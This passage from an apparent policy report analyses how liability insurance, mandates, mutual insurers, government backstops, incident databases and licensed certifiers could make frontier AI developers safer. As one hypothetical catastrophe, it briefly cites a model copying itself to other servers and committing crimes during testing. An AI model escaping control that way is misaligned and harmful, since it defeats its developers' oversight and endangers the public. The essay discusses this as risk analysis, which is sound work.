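The insurer has $10 million to spend. It could pay for a safety test that reduces the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.9%, which would save it $8 million in expected payouts. Or it could pay lawyers to keep damaging findings out of writing. If this reduces the victims' chance of winning from 40% to 20%, it saves the insurer $40 million in expected payouts. The lawyers are the better investment for the insurer, but they don't make the public any safer, and they may increase the danger by discouraging the developer from writing down its mistakes.

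Under strict liability, the insurer expects to pay $200 million, and hiding evidence of negligence saves it nothing. The safety test saves it 0.1% of $20 billion, or $20 million, which is twice what the test costs.

Strict liability narrows the gap between liability and harm but does not close it. Victims still have to prove that the developer's model caused their losses. If criminals used an AI model to plan an attack, records of their conversations with it might be the only proof. An insurer could therefore save money by advising the developer to keep fewer records. Strict liability also does not cover harm for which nobody can claim damages.

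Insurers sometimes choose the cheaper route, as the cyber insurers' lawyers in section 6 show. Talesh's 2015 study *Legal Intermediaries*, which Trout cites, also found this tendency among insurers covering discrimination claims, who mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits and did less to promote fair treatment. Some of this advice may help employees too, since a manager who has to give reasons for a dismissal may think harder about it. But an employer can also document an unfair dismissal thoroughly. A fall in lawsuits could therefore reflect either fairer treatment or better records, so a researcher would have to measure how employers treated people to learn whether the coaching reduced discrimination.

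Trout adds that an insurer might resist a new safeguard. Once some developers adopt it, a court may decide that any reasonable developer would have done so, which makes developers without it easier to sue. An insurer that covers both kinds of developer could then face more claims. Strict liability also removes this worry.

### What a crude premium can still do

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to set premiums by company size and industry, as cyber insurers do, and argue that companies would then learn that investing in safety doesn't lower their premiums. They are right about the incentive to take care. But an inaccurate premium can still be useful, because the overall price can be wrong while the discount for safety is right, or the reverse.

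Suppose the insurer in the worked example overestimates the danger and charges $600 million for cover that should cost $200 million. If it still takes off $100 million when the developer adopts the safety measure, it rewards that measure correctly. The high price might deter the developer from buying cover, but a developer that has to buy it would respond to the discount. A crude premium, by contrast, may be about right in total but doesn't fall when the developer becomes more careful.

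Trout argues that even crude premiums discourage excessive activity (section 6), but that depends on the rate. If a developer pays its insurer one cent for every extra dollar of revenue, it will give up only business that makes less than a cent of profit per dollar, so few developers would slow down.

Revenue may also be the wrong basis for premiums. In one catastrophe in Trout's 2025 paper, a model copies itself to other servers and commits crimes while its developer is still testing it. The model has earned nothing at that point, so the test would add nothing to a premium based on revenue. A premium based on the computing power a developer uses would better reflect this risk, but it would also make safety experiments more expensive.

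An insurer that can't base premiums on how careful a customer is can still require obvious precautions. To show how poorly companies secure AI, Schwarcz and Wolff cite an IBM study in which 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those had no access controls for their AI. The study also suggests that insurers could already require deployers to have such controls. But it doesn't show how many breaches this would prevent, because many companies that escaped a breach may have lacked the same controls.

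### Who gains from prevention?

*The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (Abraham and Schwarcz, 2022) raises an objection that applies even when an insurer knows how to reduce harm. An insurer that pays to prevent losses has to share the gains with its competitors. Suppose five insurers each cover a fifth of an industry. One spends $10 million to find out which safeguard works, then requires that safeguard on its application form, where the other four can copy it. The safeguard prevents $30 million of claims across the industry. The first insurer saves only $6 million of that, so it loses $4 million on research that leaves the five insurers $20 million better off overall.

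Insurers face a similar problem when they work with a single customer. If an insurer spends a year helping a company improve its security, the company can take its better record to another insurer at renewal and ask for a lower price. The first insurer then has only one year to recover what it spent.

Trout accepts that cooperation between insurers, such as the crash-test institute in section 3, is the exception. He proposes that one insurer, preferably a mutual, cover all the major developers, so that it would keep the whole $30 million. That answers the objection about shared gains, but it removes competition, which is the main reason insurers price by risk at all (section 1). A developer with only one possible insurer can't leave if that insurer ignores its safety work. If the insurer is a mutual, the developer would have to persuade its competitors to give it a discount.

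Sharkey and Abraham later predicted, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, that worries about whether insurers can cover AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, and that policies naming AI will grow as cyber insurance did. This is compatible with the earlier objection, since cyber insurance grew without much evidence that it prevented break-ins.

Michigan's tank owners could choose between several insurers, and those insurers rewarded safer tanks even while competing for customers. Engineers already knew why steel rusts and whether a second wall helps, so no insurer had to pay for that research. Competing insurers can use existing safety knowledge to set premiums, but they have much less reason to pay for new knowledge, and much of the knowledge needed to make frontier AI safer doesn't exist yet.

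## Which laws and insurance arrangements could create those conditions for frontier AI?

Frontier developers don't have to buy liability insurance, courts haven't settled what developers would owe after a disaster, and developers decide how much an insurer gets to see. Lawmakers could change all three. A change would make insurers more useful for safety if it gave them more to lose from a disaster, made it clearer who has to pay, or let outsiders find out how dangerous a model is.

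The most detailed plans come from Trout, who wrote the first in 2024 as an independent researcher and now works for AIUC. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, proposes that the law require developers to carry insurance and have their insurers check how safe they are. Weil also co-wrote the AIUC-led *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The CSIS paper recommends collecting better information first and preparing a federal backstop in case the market fails. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent certifiers for AI, paid for that paper.

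| Proposal | Who must insure | For what harm | Up to what limit | With whom | Who pays above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout, 2024 | Frontier developers | Catastrophes and near-catastrophes | A legal cap on liability | Pooled insurers or a mutual | Government |
| Trout, 2025: broad mandate, which he rejects | Many developers and deployers | Mostly routine harm | About $100 million | Any insurer, including a captive | The company, while it can |
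| Trout, 2025: narrow mandate | A few frontier developers | Named catastrophes | $2 billion or more | A mutual or joint insurer, no captives | The developer, up to any cap |
| *Reinsuring AI*, 2025 | Frontier developers | Routine harm and catastrophes | Separate layers | Private insurers and an industry pool | Federal reinsurance |
| Weil, 2026 | Frontier developers | Harm that private insurers can pay for | A legal minimum | Insurers that also verify safety | Other developers, then perhaps government |
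| CSIS, 2026 | No general duty | Catastrophes that hit many companies | About $500 million | Private insurers | An industry pool, then government |

### Making the developer alone liable

Trout's 2024 plan applies only to what he calls Critical AI Occurrences, events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The law might define them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, or the target, such as a power grid. The developer would owe damages for these events however careful it had been, and victims could sue nobody else. The developer could still argue that a victim had failed to limit the damage.

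This proposal does the most to clarify liability, but somebody has to decide which events qualify. Suppose a faulty AI agent shuts down one hospital's network for a day, and engineers disagree about whether the failure could have spread across the country. If the event qualifies, patients can claim from the developer without proving fault; otherwise they may have to prove negligence, perhaps against the hospital. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides a similar question after a reactor accident, but no American agency has that job for AI. CSIS sees the same difficulty with a federal backstop, and wants the law to specify the type of failure, the size of loss and the official who decides. Lawsuits over what qualifies could otherwise take up the programme's first decade. CSIS cites Merck's long dispute with its insurers over NotPetya as a warning.

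Shielding deployers from lawsuits also protects a deployer that has switched off the model's safeguards. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a milder version, in which victims can sue only the developer but the developer can recover money from others who share the blame. This would give deployers a reason to be careful, but they would need to insure against the same disaster as the developer, a duplication that exclusive liability is supposed to avoid.

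The cap on liability is the most doubtful part of the plan. Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays, so a cap well above that amount would barely reduce what victims receive. He thinks a cap much higher than about $200 billion would not make developers more careful, and that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap.

The argument about premiums works only if the law requires developers to insure their whole liability. An insurer that sells a $2 billion policy pays at most $2 billion, whether the developer's liability is capped at $20 billion or unlimited. The argument about bankruptcy was stronger in 2024 than it is now that investors may value OpenAI at more than $1 trillion. If a developer could pay $300 billion but its liability was capped at $200 billion, an accident that did $300 billion of damage would leave victims or taxpayers to bear $100 billion in losses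 that shareholders could have paid.

Trout also argues that AI will bring benefits its developers can't charge for, which would justify keeping their premiums affordable. That may be a good reason to subsidise developers, but a cap is a poor way to do so, because the developers most likely to cause damage above the cap benefit most from it.

### A broad mandate and a narrow one

In his 2025 paper, Trout compares two ways to write a compulsory insurance law. The broad version would cover many developers and deployers, require policies of around $100 million, and let insurers choose their own exclusions. He expects several specialist insurers to compete for this business, perhaps underpricing policies to win customers and gather claims data. They would exclude catastrophes if they could. The largest AI companies would insure themselves through captives, which would satisfy the law without putting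 any outsider's money at risk.

The narrow mandate would apply only to the few developers at the frontier and only to specific catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover, and insurers could not exclude attacks on infrastructure, chemical or biological weapons, or failures that spread through widely used agents. Captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure, would not qualify. The insurer would also need a strong financial rating, such as an A from AM Best, so that developers couldn't pressure it to underprice the risk.

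Even $2 billion of accurately priced cover would change a developer's own calculation very little. In section 9's example, the $300 million safety measure saved an uninsured developer $50 million a year. With that cover, it would save $60 million a year.

The insurer would have a better reason to act. If it covered five developers for $2 billion each, and each had a 1% chance a year of a full loss, halving that chance at all five would save the insurer:

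5 × 0.5% × $2 billion = $50 million a year

That would pay for a large team of inspectors. Insiders told Trout that insurers already give disproportionate attention to policies above about $100 million. So if the narrow mandate made developers safer, it would do so mostly through inspections and conditions of cover, which developers could no longer avoid by going uninsured.

An insurance mandate also won't work if no insurer sells the required cover. Trout expects the ordinary market to fail well before cover reaches $2 billion, and he doesn't want lawmakers to halt AI development by accident.

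### A mutual or a compulsory joint insurer

Trout proposes that lawmakers encourage the developers to set up a mutual, and threaten them with a more expensive joint underwriting association if they don't. In such an association, insurers have to jointly offer a type of cover that the ordinary market won't. He compares this with the creation of American Nuclear Insurers, although nuclear insurers had already begun pooling their capacity before Congress made operators buy insurance.

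Insurers suggested a range of prices to Trout. At the middle of that range, 8% of the limit, each developer would pay $160 million a year for $2 billion of cover. Trout expects a mutual to be much cheaper than a joint insurer, because a mutual could return whatever it didn't need for claims and expenses, while a joint insurer would have to pay its investors. But the members of a mutual have to provide the capital themselves. To pay a single $2 billion claim, five members would need to put in $400 million each or buy reinsurance. If one technique defeated the safeguards of all five, they could face $10 billion in claims, and the mutual would run out of money.

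**Inspection.** A mutual could borrow engineers from its members, much as nuclear operators lend staff to inspect each other's plants. It would also give members a reason to care about one another's mistakes. If one of the five caused a $2 billion loss, the other four would pay $1.6 billion of it. The member responsible would pay only $400 million, so the mutual would have to charge riskier members more or give them a large deductible, and the members themselves would vote on those penalties. A joint insurer would be more independent of the developers, but it would have to hire outside experts, and Trout expects it to spend less on prevention.

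Trout cites a study of housing insurance in Switzerland to support the idea that a single insurer works harder to prevent losses. The monopolies in that study were public and insured buildings, whose dangers are well understood, so the study is weak evidence for how a private mutual of AI developers would behave.

A mutual could restrict competition if its members wrote safety rules or set contributions that a newcomer couldn't afford. A premium of $160 million is minor for OpenAI but might be a start-up's whole budget. In 2024 Trout answered that the industry tends towards monopoly anyway, but that is a poor reason for the law to speed up the process. He later made a better suggestion, that the required cover could rise with a developer's activity. It should not depend on revenue alone, because a company with few customers can still train a dangerous model. The narrow mandate also leaves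 out companies behind the frontier, and lawmakers could oblige the mutual to admit any developer that meets published conditions.

When the law requires insurance and only one insurer sells it, a refusal amounts to a ban. Developers would need a way to appeal, and someone would have to check that the premiums were fair. Trout accepted in 2024 that a regulator might have to control prices. But an official reviewing a refusal would also have to judge whether the model was too dangerous to insure, which takes the technical expertise governments are said to lack.

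Another common worry is that private regulation will leave the government with no reason to build its own expertise. Trout calls the worry justified, but replies that insurers and regulators can strengthen each other, and that insurers sometimes try out a precaution before the law requires it, as with airbags. The nuclear industry's example only partly supports his reply, because the industry's inspection body worked alongside a regulator that could close plants. The example doesn't support passing a mandate as a substitute for such a regulator.

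Insurers may also use their influence to make it harder for victims to claim. Trout answers that victims' lawyers balance insurers' lawyers within bar associations, that courts often award more against insured defendants, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little sign of insurers' influence. These answers are reasonable for an industry with many insurers and many injured people, but less convincing for a single mutual owned by some of the world's richest companies, because the future victims of a catastrophe have no organisation to lobby for them.

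### Who pays above the private limit

The three-tier plan in Nicholas Stetler's *Reinsuring AI* puts an industry pool for recurring losses between compulsory private insurance and federal reinsurance. Pooling the recurring losses seems odd from a safety point of view, because insurers can learn to price them, and so a careful developer could most easily earn a discount on them. If every member paid the pool the same, careful developers would subsidise careless ones, as owners of good fuel tanks subsidised owners of bad ones under Michigan's state fund. The federal tier is more promising, because the plan attaches conditions to it that the government can revise. Officials could demand tests and access to records before they agreed to reinsure a developer. Stetler offers this as an alternative to licensing, but it would differ little from licensing if developers had to insure and could do so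 only on federal conditions.

CSIS proposes that Congress design a backstop now and activate it only when there is enough loss data to set the amounts. Private insurers would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry pool would pay up to the low tens of billions, and the government would pay only after that. Under this order, insurers and developers would still have a financial stake in preventing accidents.

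CSIS says the backstop would cost nothing if private insurers manage without it. But a promise of help can make developers less careful even before anyone makes a claim. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that the government charge a fee for the backstop or attach security requirements to it. The government could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests, for example of how much a model helps with biological weapons. No private evaluator could run those tests, so the scores might help insurers price catastrophes more than the backstop would.

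Leung and colleagues think a government backstop could pay for more losses than any other arrangement but has the weakest political prospects, because no AI failure has yet hit enough policyholders at once to force a decision. If a government waits until it has to rescue the market during a crisis, it is in a poor position to ask for safety measures in return.

Two other proposals would raise the money elsewhere. Weil wants all frontier developers to share the cost of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as nuclear operators do. This would give developers a reason to watch each other, but nuclear operators already shared each other's losses before Three Mile Island and did little to police each other. Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose catastrophe bonds and argue that these could also push developers towards tougher safety standards. Leung and colleagues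 object that AI has no agreed measurement, like the wind speed used for some hurricane bonds, to determine when investors lose their money.

### Punitive damages for a near miss

Premiums won't reflect disasters too large for any insurer to pay for, as Weil accepts. The punitive damages he proposes for near misses (section 8) would make the developer pay for that risk after a smaller accident:

punitive damages = expected cost of the catastrophe ÷ chance of the near miss

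Suppose a developer's weak security creates a 1% chance a year of a $100 million accident. It also creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe that nobody could pay for. The catastrophe has an expected cost of $100 million a year. To charge the developer for it through the smaller accident, the court would award:

$100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion

The developer's expected liability rises from $1 million a year to $101 million, so it gains far more from better security. No other proposal here gives developers a financial reason to prevent disasters that nobody could compensate for.

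The right award depends on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody knows. If the chance was one in a million, the right amount is $1 billion, and if it was one in 10,000, the right amount is $100 billion. An award of $10 billion would also be 100 times the actual damage, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court said that punitive damages much more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. Some states don't let insurers pay punitive damages. In those states, the award would frighten shareholders but not affect the premium.

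*Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that scholars disagree about whether to limit punitive damages, and that limits would make developers easier to insure. Large awards would also give developers a strong reason not to report near misses, which insurers and rival developers need to know about.

### Incident reports and imagined disasters

CSIS proposes an incident database at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to make it safer for companies to report when AI goes wrong. Companies would report routine incidents voluntarily. NIST would remove identifying details and give the companies some legal protection, as the aviation system in section 4 does for pilots. Companies would have to report severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure through a separate track, and Congress would stop plaintiffs from obtaining those reports for use in lawsuits.

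This is the least controversial of the proposals. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends both tracks. Schwarcz and Wolff want compulsory reporting in a standard format, even though they doubt that insurers will make AI safer. CSIS would build the database first because its other recommendations depend on the data.

CSIS also argues that AI incidents are safer to share than software flaws, because an attacker learns nothing useful from a report that a chatbot invented a medical code. That is true of most deployers' mistakes, but a report that explains how somebody got past a frontier model's safeguards would help attackers, so NIST would have to restrict access to the reports that matter most for catastrophes. The legal protection could also make it harder for victims to prove their case, because they may need the same facts. They would need those facts less under strict liability, since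 they would not have to prove carelessness.

Reports can't describe a disaster that hasn't happened. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) suggest copying an exercise from the federal terrorism insurance programme:

1. Once a year, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail. In 2026, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider.
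2. Insurers work out what they would owe under their existing policies. Since 2017 all but the smallest have had to take part.
3. A contractor combines the answers, and the Treasury receives anonymous totals. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, losses came to more than $240 billion.

The terrorism programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year to run, so an AI version would be cheap to try. It would make insurers search old policies for AI cover they never charged for, and some would probably respond by adding exclusions. Insurers would still not know how likely the disaster is or which developer is most likely to cause it.

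The same is true of CSIS's proposal to set a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI. Lloyd's began requiring such statements for cyberattacks in 2019. Customers who learn that they have no cover can at least look for some.

### Who should choose the certifier?

An insurer that can't judge a model could rely on a certificate. Fathom wants governments to license independent verification organisations, private bodies that would check AI systems against safety goals set by the state. Under most plans of this kind, the developer chooses and pays the certifier.

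Weil compares this to the credit rating agencies before 2008, whose customers could shop for a generous rating. A certifier that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and a government that knew enough to catch lenient certifiers would have less need for certifiers. He would have insurers choose the certifier or do the certification themselves, because they pay if the assessment is wrong. He notes that Underwriters Laboratories earned its reputation while it answered to fire insurers. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but they still want the tests to be strict because a faulty product would hurt their own customers. Frontier AI differs because many of the people a model could harm are not its developer's customers.

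Under his plan, the government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. A policy would cover the whole developer for a year. The insurer would review it sooner if the developer began a large new training run, let people download a model, or found that a model could do more than earlier tests had shown.

CSIS, which Fathom funded, replies that nobody supervised the rating agencies, whereas certifiers would need a public licence and their staff could not own shares in the companies they check. An insurer that relied on a certificate would also still be risking its own money. The licensing and share-ownership rules would prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but a developer could still pick the most lenient licensed certifier.

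Weil's plan has a weaker version of the same problem. Developers would choose their insurers, and an insurer that thought a model was very dangerous would lose the customer to one that didn't. The lenient insurer would pay for its mistake, but only up to the policy limit. Weil admits that in extreme catastrophes an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. For those he wants public oversight to continue, and he would make insurers publish their risk assessments and be liable for false ones. His claim that the government could supervise this without AI expertise therefore holds only for smaller losses. If the law allowed captive insurers, the developer's own subsidiary would choose the certifier.

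A state could avoid the problem without waiting for compulsory insurance by assigning certifiers to developers itself.

### What the law requires so far

Connecticut has gone furthest in licensing certifiers. According to CSIS, a law signed in June 2026 lets the state's consumer protection department license up to five certifiers in a pilot that starts in July 2027. Courts will give a participating company's certificate some weight in a lawsuit, though it won't shield the company entirely. The University of Connecticut will then recommend whether to make the scheme permanent. The pilot could give insurers better information about deployers, but it is voluntary, so a frontier developer can choose not to take part.

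An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires frontier developers to hire outside auditors and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. CSIS objects that the state doesn't license the auditors, set standards for their independence or attach any legal consequence to their findings. The incident reports may be more useful to an insurer than the audits.

California's SB 813 proposed giving developers some protection from lawsuits if a state-approved private body certified them. Accounts of what happened to the bill conflict. Weil wrote in July that it had failed, CSIS treated its fate as open in August, and according to a September report it had been signed. A signed version may differ from the one they described, so only the official text can settle what California now requires. CSIS notes that the state's elected insurance commissioner could encourage insurers to charge certified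 companies less without any new law.

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would make the largest developers hire licensed certifiers that report to federal officials. Weil says one amendment could tie the bill to compulsory insurance. An earlier draft would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years, and CSIS thinks the duties in Illinois are a borderline case for that suspension.

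The White House accord is weaker than any of these. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed that the companies would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so if a company dismissed an auditor for finding too much, the accord would give victims and insurers no grounds to act.
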